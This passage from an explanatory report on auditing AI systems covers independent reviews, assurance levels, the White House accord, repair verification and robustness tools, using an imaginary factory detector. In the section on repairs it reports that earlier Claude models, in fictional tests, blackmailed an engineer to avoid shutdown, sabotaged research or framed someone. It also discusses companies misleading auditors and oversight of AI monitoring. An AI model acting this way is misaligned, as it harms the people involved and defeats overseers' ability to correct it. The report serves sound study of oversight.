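The other case is a company's assessment of its own risks. In a March review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the evidence was public, such as the report itself and METR's measurements of the model. Anthropic also shared nonpublic evidence, including another version of the report.

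METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the published report, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the published report would have judged the monitoring too favourably, however carefully they read it. But the public can't examine those examples and has to trust METR's account of them.

Reviewers can make that trust easier. In the March review, METR listed the public and non-public evidence separately, so readers could tell which evidence they could examine themselves. When METR reviewed another report, on the risks of automating AI research, it published both the original and updated text of its review, with an appendix on the differences. An auditor of the factory could do the same if the supplier asked for changes to a draft.

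### Levels of assurance

Customers who read that "independent experts reviewed the system" can't tell whether the experts spent six days or six months on it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference visible. They designed the levels for companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the peak of current practice. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and look at the company as a whole, including how it makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. A level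 4 audit could rule out that the company had deceived the auditors about anything important.

The swapped-responses experiment suggests why level 4 is so far off. Even with access to every hidden layer of a very small classifier, the probes were often wrong about whether a response was genuine. A large company could mislead auditors in many other ways, such as giving them a different version of the model or incomplete logs.

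The levels grade the auditor's evidence, not the system, so a model found unsafe in a level 2 audit would have a higher number than a sound model with a level 1 audit. Buyers may mistakenly take a higher number to mean a better product. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold, much as the factory's finding would lapse if the lens changed.

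Some of the proposal's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research. Others work for UL Solutions, a product-testing company, and the AI Underwriting Company, which certifies AI agents. The recommendation to expand auditing quickly would bring such organisations more work, though that doesn't make the proposed levels wrong.

### Who pays, accredits and checks the auditors

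Usually, the company under audit pays. If it can also choose the auditor and decide what to publish, even honest auditors can produce a misleading record. Suppose that any one auditor has a 20% chance of passing a flawed model. A company that hires three, who make their mistakes independently, and publishes only the best result gets its pass with a probability of

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

Brundage and colleagues propose limiting this with standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit work and industry jobs, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. It would also help to require companies to register each audit before it starts and to publish at least the verdict. This rule would have to cover abandoned audits.

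Somebody must also check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with different grades and specialities, overseen by a non-profit "auditor of auditors". The non-profit would be modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also suggest legal protection for researchers who examine systems in good faith and follow established practice. Without it, researchers who audit a system uninvited risk being sued over the queries they send.

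Even accredited auditors can be asked to carry out a poorly designed audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow in scope to change how employers behave.

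### What the White House accord requires

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists its main commitments. Each company is to set up internal controls and engage an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work. A board committee at each company is to review the internal and external auditors' reports.

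Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law later.

Each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors' results have no deadline. Because the hiring deadline comes first, auditors may start work before the standards exist, and each company writes its own standards. This could work well if auditors could object to a weak standard, but it could also leave them certifying whatever the company found easy to meet.

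In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in Fortune, Desai (2026) objects to another gap in the accord, which doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements. But the objection is sound, because a firm that helped design a company's controls could apparently also audit them.

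The published commitments also do not mention robustness in the sense of a claim with conditions and a pass mark. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the aim of ensuring that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could turn this into a robustness claim by stating the level of access, the kinds of task and the number of trials over which a model must stay within its limits. The accord leaves this to the companies and their auditors.

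An unfavorable report under the accord goes to a committee of the company's own board. Kun argues that accountability also requires someone who can impose a penalty, which the outside auditor can't do here. The auditor can show that the controls failed, but the company still decides whether to repair them.

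## Who fixes a failure, and how is the fix checked?

Auditors report failures, the system's owner decides which are worth repairing, and engineers make the repairs. The finding about the imaginary factory's detector is still open. At a blur radius of 1.2 pixels, the detector finds 84% of defects, but the claim requires 90%.

### From report to closure

An engineer starts by reproducing the failure. The factory's report gives an expected result of 64 accepted parts out of 400, so an engineer who gets 20 knows that the two set-ups differ and shouldn't repair anything yet. A good report makes this step quick. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) describes 53 reports of software bugs that AI had helped to find by feeding programs unusual inputs. Each report named the version and component, and included a minimal input that triggered the bug and the commands to run it. The submitters also checked that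 the bug still occurred in the latest version. Maintainers had given a definite verdict on 39 of the reports and accepted 37 as valid.

Someone then has to rank the findings, which can be hard. Blur lets about six extra defective parts reach customers on one working day in 20. A failure that added one such part every day would do more harm in total, but only blur breaks the factory's limit of five a day. The factory may also decide not to fix a failure, which is legitimate if the record shows who decided and why. One of the two rejected bug reports concerned a robustness problem that the maintainers didn't consider worth fixing.

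After ranking the findings, the engineers look for the cause, choose a repair and retest. Someone else should then close the finding, because an engineer who has spent weeks on a repair wants it to work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for audits within AI companies, gives each required repair a deadline and a follow-up audit. The company's restrictions stay in place until the finding is marked "Remediation Verified". In the factory, inspectors would keep checking parts by hand until the repair was verified.

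### Should the auditor design the repair?

An auditor who recommends a fix has a conflict of interest when checking it. If the auditor tells the factory to retrain the detector on blurred images and the retrained detector does badly, the auditor has to report that their own advice failed, and might be tempted to call the result good enough. An auditor who also sells repairs has a reason to find faults that need them. ModelAuditor, the automated tool for medical classifiers, raises a similar problem because it both suggests retraining methods and evaluates the retrained model.

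But the auditor may understand the failure better than anyone else. A small factory that bought its detector may employ nobody who can turn a result like "84% at 1.2 pixels" into a plan for fixing it, so the finding could go unused.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly audits of very large online platforms and search engines, the auditor recommends fixes, but the platform chooses what to do and is responsible for it. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains that auditors must add operational recommendations to any opinion that isn't positive. The platform then has a month to adopt a report setting out its measures, and must justify its decision if it doesn't follow a recommendation, according to the text of the law in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

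The factory could do the same. Its auditor could state what a repair must achieve and suggest likely causes, while the engineers design the repair. If the engineers adopt a specific design that the auditor proposed, a different auditor should do the retest.

### Where to make the repair

Owotogbe and colleagues describe measures at several stages, from cleaning or adding data to rejecting doubtful predictions after deployment. The factory could also change the software around the model or the conditions in which it uses the detector.

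| What changes | Example in the factory | Evidence the repair needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Correct wrong labels; add photographs of blurred hairline cracks | A second check of the labels; proof that no test images entered the training set; a full retest of the retrained model |
| Training | Train on the worst blur within the stated range | A full retest, including sharp images and other disturbances |
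| Surrounding software | Replace the step that shrinks each image | A retest of the whole line, since every image changes |
| Outputs | Send doubtful parts to an inspector | The number of parts sent, the correct decisions lost, and the share of defects the inspectors catch |
| Conditions of use | Clean the lens weekly; stop using the detector above a set level of blur | Logs showing that staff follow the rule; a test of the blur alarm; the error rate of whatever replaces the detector |

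Replacing the shrinking step looks like the best choice, because the detector found 368 of the 400 parts (92%) without it. But the 95% interval runs from 89% to 94%, so the result doesn't yet show that the detector meets the claim. If the detector kept finding 92%, the factory would need to test about 900 defective parts for the whole interval to be above 90%.

Changing the outputs is attractive when nobody can retrain the model, but it can replace correct answers, and an average can hide that loss. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, added a way to abstain to a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images. A small program scores how likely the question is to be answerable. The system replaces the model's answer with "none of the above" only if that score falls below a threshold, so the threshold determines how many correct answers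 are lost. The results below are for 5,626 answerable questions and 5,052 unanswerable ones.

| Threshold | Correct answers lost | Unanswerable questions handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0 | 54.63% |
| Set to lose none on separate calibration data | 0 | 61.94% |
| Set to lose at most 0.5% on that data | 8 | 74.05% |
| The program's default | 298 | 92.16% |

The default looks best if the auditor reads only the last column. A factory faces a similar choice when it sends doubtful parts to an inspector, though inspecting a good part takes a few minutes and the part isn't lost. Zhang's method also can't correct a wrong answer to an answerable question.

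Withdrawing the detector from a setting also needs evidence, because whatever replaces it makes mistakes too. If tired inspectors find only 80% of defects by hand, switching off a detector that finds 84% lets more defects through. The factory would do better to use both on blurred days, or to stop the line until someone has cleaned the lens.

### Repairs that fit only the audit's cases

If the engineers retrain the detector on the 400 audited parts, it may learn to recognise those parts and still miss others. Anthropic had a related problem with its Claude models. In tests that used fictional dilemmas, earlier models sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to take such actions. The model was scored on three of these tests, which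 gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a temptation similar to those in the three tests and didn't give in. The average rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. Nearly three times as much of this data brought it down to about 1%. Anyone who looked only at these tests would have concluded that the failure was fixed.

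But training on cases like the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the same pattern. Anthropic had trained it on such cases, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from the training examples. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of repair makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

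A different dataset worked better. In it, the AI gives thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, so the AI never faces the dilemma itself. Training on this dataset matched the best test score with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better than the others on the separate audit. The explanations again seem to have mattered. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to better fit Anthropic's principles, the misbehaviour rate rose to 19%.

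The experiments used older models, and Anthropic was testing its own work. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as one particular trick for getting round a model's safeguards. The shrinking step is probably a narrow problem. If the detector had instead learned to rely on crisp edges, the 400 parts would only be a sample of a broader weakness.

The usual remedy is to hold back some test cases. Before sharing the failures, the auditor divides the parts at random, gives one half to the engineers for diagnosis and keeps the other half for the retest. The auditor should also test conditions similar to those in the original finding, such as smearing from vibration, because a repair that fixes the cause should help there too. Anthropic's separate audits served this purpose for Claude.

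Held-back cases become less reliable as a check each time they are reused, however. As with hiring several auditors, each extra attempt gives a useless repair another chance to pass by luck. The engineers can also learn from each result, even if they never see the images. The auditor should therefore limit the number of attempts or use new held-back cases each time. Zhang froze the model and both calibrated thresholds before a final test on images that the project had never used, and applying either threshold lost no correct answers on 912 answerable questions.

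### Repairs that break what worked

A repaired model can pass the retest and still fail on cases that the old one handled correctly. Researchers call each of these a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the rate as

negative flip rate = cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong / all cases.

Suppose the old detector judges 900 of 1,000 parts correctly. The repaired detector corrects 50 of the old one's mistakes but misjudges 30 parts that the old one got right. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, and the negative flip rate is 30/1,000, or 3%. Of the repaired detector's 80 mistakes, 30 are new. If those 30 are all cracked parts and the 50 corrections are all scratches, the factory has made its product more dangerous.

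Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, instead calculate the rate as a share of the cases that the old model got right, which here gives 30/900, or 3.3%. A report should state which denominator it uses.

The factory can find negative flips by running both detectors on the same photographs. A flip can only occur where the detectors disagree, so an inspector would need to examine 80 parts instead of 1,000.

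Negative flips can occur even when the model stays the same. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures those that appear when developers replace only the part of a system that looks up documents. Changing the factory's shrinking step could likewise cause new mistakes on sharp images. Repairs written by AI also need this check. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), four Claude models repaired security flaws in code, and 15% to 22% of the repairs introduced at least one new finding.

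Engineers can reduce negative flips during training by making the new model imitate the old one's outputs on cases that the old one got right. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to models that must learn new categories, as a detector would if the factory began making a new part. During training, the method adds a bonus to the new categories' scores. The model then has to separate the old categories more clearly to get them right, and it keeps that separation when the bonus is removed. It also learns from two other models, the old model and a model trained normally on all the categories.

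On ImageNet, this cut the negative flip rate from 9.15% to 6.09% with almost no change in overall error. On CIFAR100, a collection of small images, the rate fell from 14.04% to 9.26%. The new model still got thousands of images wrong that the old one had classified correctly. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) uses a simpler method that blends the weights of the old and new models.

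Methods that protect ordinary accuracy can greatly reduce robustness. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) compared seven image classifiers built to resist attacks. When they replaced one classifier with a more robust one, roughly 2% to 6% of the test images went from safe to vulnerable. In one case, they trained the replacement to imitate the old model on unaltered images. Its error on those images fell from 12.89% to 5.35%, but its error under attack rose from 40.65% to 84.05%.

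Angioni and colleagues' own method also applies the imitation to attacked images, and in that case kept the error under attack at 40.45%. But across ten such replacements, it reduced the share of newly vulnerable images by only 0.18 percentage points on average. No training method yet removes the need to retest everything the original claim covered.

Another option is to keep the old model and send it the cases the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu looked for signals that predict these cases when language models are updated. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities that the two models gave to the same answer helped more often. No signal was best everywhere, so a company would have to test which one works for each update and pay to run two models.

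It is simpler to set a limit on negative flips before the repair begins, as the factory did with its pass mark before the first test. The limit should be stricter for dangerous defects. The factory might accept 3% negative flips overall but no newly missed cracks among the cracked parts it tests.

### Whether outside audits lead to repairs

The best-known evidence comes from facial analysis. In *Gender Shades*, an audit published in 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well commercial software classified faces as male or female. They named three companies and showed that their products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini retested those products in August 2018, along with products from two companies that the first audit hadn't named. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage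 points, between a product's error rates for its worst and best groups.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
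| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and their largest improvements were for darker-skinned women. In 2018, the two other companies had error rates similar to those of the named companies a year earlier. This makes it likely that being named led to repairs, but nobody had tested the other two in 2017, so they may have been improving as well. The comparison also covered only five companies, and Raji and Buolamwini didn't choose the other two at random.

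The companies may have tuned their repairs to the audit. They didn't have its photographs, but the published paper explained how to rebuild the collection. IBM's case also shows why someone other than the fixer should check a repair. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the outside retest found 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers its software gave with a confidence score of at least 99%.

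Newer evidence comes from the platform audits under the Digital Services Act, which check compliance with legal duties, not robustness. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that the share of audited obligations with negative opinions fell from 11% in the first year to 6% in the second. But in the second year, 43% of the reports contained a negative opinion on the duty to promptly tell people who reported content what the platform had decided and how to challenge the decision. KPMG saw "limited evidence of durable remediation" here, even though auditors must include recommendations with negative opinions.

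The overall fall is hard to interpret because the second year included four platforms that hadn't been audited before. Auditors also used different methods for the same duties. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) found this in the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It recommends simulating users and watching what a platform does, because documents can be wrong. It cites research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for showing a video to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who closed a finding because TikTok now displayed explanations would have missed that this explanation was false.

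*SoK* (2026) examined 1,417 notices of software security flaws from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives companies 120 days to fix a reported flaw. For flaws that companies fixed, the median time from report to publication was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. When an outside report credited an AI system, Google's Chrome developers fixed the flaw in 16 to 26 days, faster than for other outside reports. But most flaws reported in bulk remain unfixed. Automated model audits that produce hundreds of findings could have the same problem, and retraining a model can take far longer than patching a line of code.

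There is less evidence about audits of the most advanced AI models. Brundage and colleagues describe public reporting on them as inconsistent, often with little detail, which makes it hard for outsiders to trace a finding to a repair. Some findings may never reach an engineer. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that only 64% of 264 AI companies had a channel for reporting security flaws, and 18% explicitly recognised flaws specific to AI.

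*FLARE-AI* (2026) adds that even experienced researchers struggle to work out where to send a report, and that companies don't normally pass reports on to other companies whose systems have the same flaw. If the factory's supplier sold the same detector and shrinking software to 39 other factories, those factories would need to hear about the blur too.

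## Which tools exist, and can auditors rely on them?

If those other factories wanted to check their detectors for the blur problem, most would probably look for ready-made software. There is plenty of it, much of it free, but few of the free robustness tools are still maintained. Two versions of the same test can also give very different results.

### What the tools do

The best-known tools are libraries of attacks, some of which also contain defences. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which IBM started, is the largest still active. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page lists the threats it covers, which include altered inputs, tampering with training data and stealing a model through queries. Foolbox and CleverHans are older and concentrate on altered inputs.

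Robustness Gym and TextFlint do a similar job for text. They reword sentences, add typing errors or pick out subsets such as long sentences, and measure how well the model performs.

Government test beds let people run tests and keep the results. Dioptra comes from NIST, the American standards institute, and left its trial phase in July 2024, according to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*. It saves a snapshot of each experiment so that others can repeat it, and NIST's *Dioptra* page lists developers, buyers and auditors as intended users. Singapore's AI Verify combines technical tests with questions about how a company manages its AI. Commercial platforms such as Weights & Biases help engineers track experiments and compare model versions.

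For the tools that Owotogbe and colleagues studied, the last column gives the status on 21 January 2026.

| Tool | Contents | Data | Access needed | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 74 attacks, 37 defences | Images, tables and others | Depends on the attack; many need the weights | Active |
| Foolbox | 55 attacks | Mostly images | Depends on the attack | Inactive; last change in 2024 |
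| CleverHans | 18 attacks, 1 defence | Mostly images | Mostly white-box | Inactive; last change in 2023 |
| Robustness Gym | 19 attacks | Text | Mostly black-box | Inactive; last change in 2021 |
| TextFlint | 16 attacks | Text | Mostly black-box | Inactive; last change in 2022 |
| Dioptra | Experiments and their records | Depends on the plug-ins | A copy of the model, at least in 2024 | Not in the study; now at release 1.1.0 |
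| AI Verify | Technical tests and process checks | Tables and images | The model or a connection to it | Not in the study |
| Commercial platforms | Tracking, testing and monitoring | Varies | Usually a connection to the model | Depends on the vendor |

The entry on Dioptra's access comes from Digital Watch's *NIST unveils AI model risk test tool*, which reported that the 2024 release worked only with models that users could download. A factory whose supplier keeps the model on its own servers would therefore be unable to use it.

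A tool can be listed in a catalogue without anyone having checked it. The OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI includes *Dioptra*, but the entry carries a notice that the OECD neither vets nor endorses the tools it lists.

### How many tools are still maintained

In an August 2026 study of open-source tools, Owotogbe and colleagues started with 11 established tools and searched the code-sharing site GitHub for more. They checked 334 candidates and kept 17, for a total of 28. Most of these deal with deliberate attacks, so a factory that needs to test for ordinary image blur has fewer to choose from.

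A tool counted as active if somebody had committed a change to the main version of its code in the previous 180 days (since 25 July 2025). Five of the 28 tools qualified: ART, SecML-Torch, SecML-Malware, ASTRA-RL and LLMart. Another 22 were inactive, and PromptBench's owner had archived it, making its code read-only.

The rule is easy to repeat but crude, since correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions counts as activity. A tool that last changed on 24 July would have narrowly counted as inactive, but 12 of the 22 inactive tools had last changed in 2023 or earlier, well before the cutoff. Popularity is also a poor guide to whether a tool is active. CleverHans has the most GitHub stars (a kind of bookmark) of any tool in the study, with 6,402, and is inactive, while ASTRA-RL has 25 and is active.

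In June 2026 OpenTrain, a site that tracks research code, listed ART's last update as 12 December 2025, 180 days earlier. If that was correct, even ART, the biggest of the five active tools, was about to become inactive under the same rule.

Owotogbe and colleagues also estimated how long a tool stays active. Averaging the lifespans of the inactive tools would have left out the five that were still going, so they used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The estimated share of tools still active at age t is

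S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every age up to t at which a tool became inactive,

where d is the number of tools that became inactive at that age and n is the number still active and under observation just before it. Suppose there are four tools. One becomes inactive after a year, one is two years old and still active, and the others become inactive after three and five years. At one year the estimate falls to 3/4. At three years only two tools remain under observation and one of them stops, so the estimate halves to 37.5%. The two-year-old tool counts for as long as anyone has watched it and then drops out.

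For the 27 tools that weren't archived, the median time to inactivity was 40.63 months, or about 3.4 years. An estimated 92.44% were still active after one year and 30.42% after five. The paper also gives a median of 34.7 months and a one-year figure of 85.7%, without explaining the difference. The two medians are almost exactly 180 days apart, so the lower one probably measures time to the last change and the higher one time to the end of the 180-day wait. Neither median is precise with so few tools. The search also favoured tools with many stars, so it may have missed less visible ones.

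### Why an inactive tool may still run

Some tools are inactive because they are finished. A script that blurs an image has little reason to change once it works. AutoAttack last changed in 2023, but its fixed settings keep results from different years comparable. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore avoid calling inactive tools abandoned.

The software around a tool does change, however. Most robustness tools depend on a framework such as PyTorch, which engineers use to build and run models, and a new version of the framework can stop an old tool from working. It is worse if the tool still runs but gives a different answer, because the auditor may not notice.

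Actively maintained tools can also cause problems. Version 1.20.0 of ART dropped support for two old frameworks, along with the attacks available only for them, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* page. An auditor who updates ART before repeating last year's audit may find that one of the tests is gone. An unchanged copy of the old version is better for an exact repeat.

A recent version of a tool is usually more secure, but only if somebody has fixed the known flaws. In May 2026, the US National Vulnerability Database published a flaw in ART up to version 1.20.1 (NVD's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026)). One of ART's components loads model files unsafely, so a malicious file could run its own code on the tester's computer. In June, the latest release was still 1.20.1, from July 2025, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page. External auditors routinely open other people's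 models, so they should do it on a computer that holds nothing else of value.

### How a library can produce a false pass

The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) gives the risk of badly programmed attacks as a reason for a shared library. Sharing code makes results easier to compare, but it also spreads any mistakes in the code to the people who use it.

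Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found a mistake in four popular libraries, including ART, Foolbox and CleverHans. If the standard attack, projected gradient descent, fooled the model at step 60 but no longer did at step 100, the final step, the libraries returned only the image from step 100. The attack then counted as a failure and the model as robust.

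One defence randomly transforms each image. In its published test, the attack succeeded on 33% of the images but discarded those results. When Pintor and colleagues corrected this and two other faults, the model's accuracy under attack fell from 32% to 0%. Maintainers may have fixed their libraries since then, but a bug like this stays in an inactive library until a user notices it.

Default settings can do as much damage as bugs. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, describe a benchmark that compares 102 implementations of attacks. For each one it plots the model's accuracy against the size of the permitted change and measures the area under the curve, which is small if the attack is strong. The score is

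optimality = (B − A) / (B − A*),

where A is the area for the attack, A* is the area for the best results of all the attacks combined, and B is the area if no attack ever worked. If B is 0.9, A is 0.6 and A* is 0.3, the attack scores 50%.

On CIFAR-10, a version of one of AutoAttack's attacks scored 90.9% when run from its original code and 26% when run from ART. *AttackBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, attributes the gap to ART's default of starting the search from five random points, where the original code starts from one. The benchmark allows 2,000 passes through the model for each image, and ART's version used them up before trying the smaller changes to the image.

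So the low score doesn't prove that ART's code is wrong, and the extra starts might help with more computing time. But an auditor on a fixed budget who kept the defaults would have overestimated the model's robustness. Using the original code isn't always safer. On ImageNet, a related attack scored 39.1% with its original code and 97% with another library's copy, which used a different loss function by default.

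A simpler problem is that a library last changed in 2021 contains no attack invented since, so passing its tests tells auditors almost nothing about whether a model can withstand an attacker who reads new papers.

The factory's blur test could go wrong in a similar way. In some image programs the blur radius is the standard deviation of the filter, and in others it is half the width of a window. Suppose an update changed the definition, so that a setting of 1.2 gave the blur that 0.9 used to give. The detector would find 91% of the defects instead of 84%, and the factory would think the problem had gone away.

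### How to check a tool and what to record

An auditor can catch many of these errors by running a test whose correct result is known in advance. Pintor and colleagues let the attack change the image without limit. It could then replace a cat with a dog, so it should succeed every time, and any failure means something is wrong with the attack. They tried this on six published models that were supposed to resist attacks. For each model, the unlimited attack failed on at least two of ten images, so they consider all six evaluations unreliable. An attack that passes this check may still be weak, because the check detects only this kind of fault.

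The factory could blur its test images until nobody can make out the parts. If the detector still distinguishes good parts from bad ones, the blurred images aren't reaching it.

An audit also needs a precise record of the tool. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording:

- the address of the code and the exact release or commit;
- the date of the test;
- the framework and the other software that the tool depends on, with their versions;
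- the settings and any known limitations;
- whether the tool was active, on what date and by what rule.

They also suggest keeping a copy of the whole software environment in case the tool later disappears. For the fourth item, "default settings" isn't enough, as the ART example shows. The record should list the number of steps, the number of random starts and the loss function, even if the auditor never changed them.

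### Which parts of an audit lack tools

Testing has more software than any other part of an audit. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) provide the fullest survey of audit tools in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*. They collected 390 tools, counting checklists and guides, and sorted them into seven stages of audit work. They also interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations.

| Stage | Example | Tools |
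|---|---|---|
| Discovering harms | A database of AI incidents | 43 |
| Choosing standards | A fairness checklist | 184 |
| Getting access | A company's interface for outside researchers | 12 |
| Collecting data | A program that gathers a website's outputs | 42 |
| Analysing performance | ART and Foolbox | 116 |
| Communicating results | A program that charts a dataset | 2 |
| Following up results | A hub for people fighting automated benefit cuts | 13 |

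The numbers are approximate. They add up to more than 390, so some tools probably count twice, and a table in the paper gives slightly higher figures for most stages. The search was mostly in English, and the interviewees worked in North America and Europe. These limitations are unlikely to explain the gap between 116 tools for analysing performance and two for communicating the results.

Many of the interviewees had built their own tools. Journalists and other outsiders wrote programs to collect data from online platforms and had to keep repairing them because the websites changed. Others assembled their own standards because the existing ones covered little besides fairness. Ojewale and colleagues found no tools for cleaning and organising audit data, although a government auditor estimated that "90% of the work" was making sense of tables and columns.

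Some auditors built their own tools because adapting an existing one would have taken longer, or because existing tools couldn't handle data on millions of users. One auditor inside a company gave a more political reason, which was that nobody could go elsewhere for a more convenient answer because the auditor's team had built the system for testing algorithms.

Later work gives some sign that the gap is narrowing. ProbeLLM searches for failures nobody listed, ModelAuditor writes reports, and audit cards and the Eticas taxonomy are meant to communicate results better. But these are mostly research projects, which doesn't show that working auditors use them. Follow-up still looks weak, since it is difficult to report flaws to AI companies. Finding out whether the gap has narrowed would require repeating the 2024 survey, because the catalogue of 28 robustness tools covers only testing.

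Interviewees in that survey also worried about maintenance. They wanted funding that would last beyond a tool's first release, and one suggested giving tools an expiry date. A supportive organisation helps but doesn't guarantee quick repairs. The Linux Foundation hosts ART, yet its maintainers have taken 173 days on average to close a reported issue. An auditor who reports a bug halfway through an audit may have to fix it themselves.

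### Should an external auditor use the company's own tools?

Auditors have good practical reasons to use the company's own tools, which already work with its system and might take an outsider weeks to replace. The factory's test script, for example, applies blur before the line's software shrinks the image. An auditor who didn't know about the shrinking might apply the blur afterwards and miss the main cause of the failure. Using the same tool also lets an auditor check the company's published figure exactly.

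The main objection is that the company decides what its tools show. Interviewees told Ojewale and colleagues that companies' interfaces often left out details such as how the data had been sampled or which version of the model was running. Some companies ask researchers to explain their plans before granting access, which gives the company time to prepare. Auditors can also lose access, as happened to some who relied on Reddit and Twitter when those companies began charging high prices for it. One journalist called inside access a possible "trap" because it shows so little, and preferred to study a system's outputs from outside.

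Independent tools carry risks too. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with a tool they had built to collect data from volunteers. Tools from outside the company can also share faults. Foolbox and CleverHans both missed attacks that succeeded early, so two auditors who used them to check each other's work would both have missed those attacks.

An auditor can get most of the benefit of both by starting with the company's tool and then checking it. At the factory, the auditor would run the existing script on the 400 parts and confirm that the detector accepts 64 of them. The auditor would then blur a few dozen of the same images with a different program and compare the two sets of blurred images, which doesn't require access to the model. If they match, the script is probably sound. Otherwise, the auditor has to find out which program is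 wrong before using either result.

This works best when the company lets the auditor read the tool's code. Ojewale and colleagues recommend publishing it, but in their survey 30.1% of the tools for analysing performance were proprietary, compared with 22.1% of all tools. If a vendor won't show its code, the auditor can test the tool on cases with known answers. For the factory's detector, these should be parts the auditor has inspected by hand and the company hasn't seen, because a check on the company's own images can't reveal what the company left out.

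## What changes when the system is a language model or an agent?

Suppose the factory adds an agent that responds to its blur alarm. The agent reads the camera's log, books a lens cleaning in the maintenance system and emails the quality manager. The robustness claim for the agent might be that it handles at least 95% of alarms correctly, regardless of the alarm's wording or the log's contents.

The agent is harder to audit than the detector. The detector answers "accept" or "reject", and an inspector can check the answer against the part. An email can be good or bad in many ways, so a person or another model has to judge each one. The agent may also handle the same alarm well one day and badly the next, because a language model's output is usually partly random. Its steps depend on each other too. If each of ten tool calls can return a normal result, an error or out-of-date data, there are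 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences of results. The company that provides the model may also replace it while the factory changes nothing.

### Why one run isn't enough

An agent that succeeds on 90% of independent attempts completes ten in a row with a probability of

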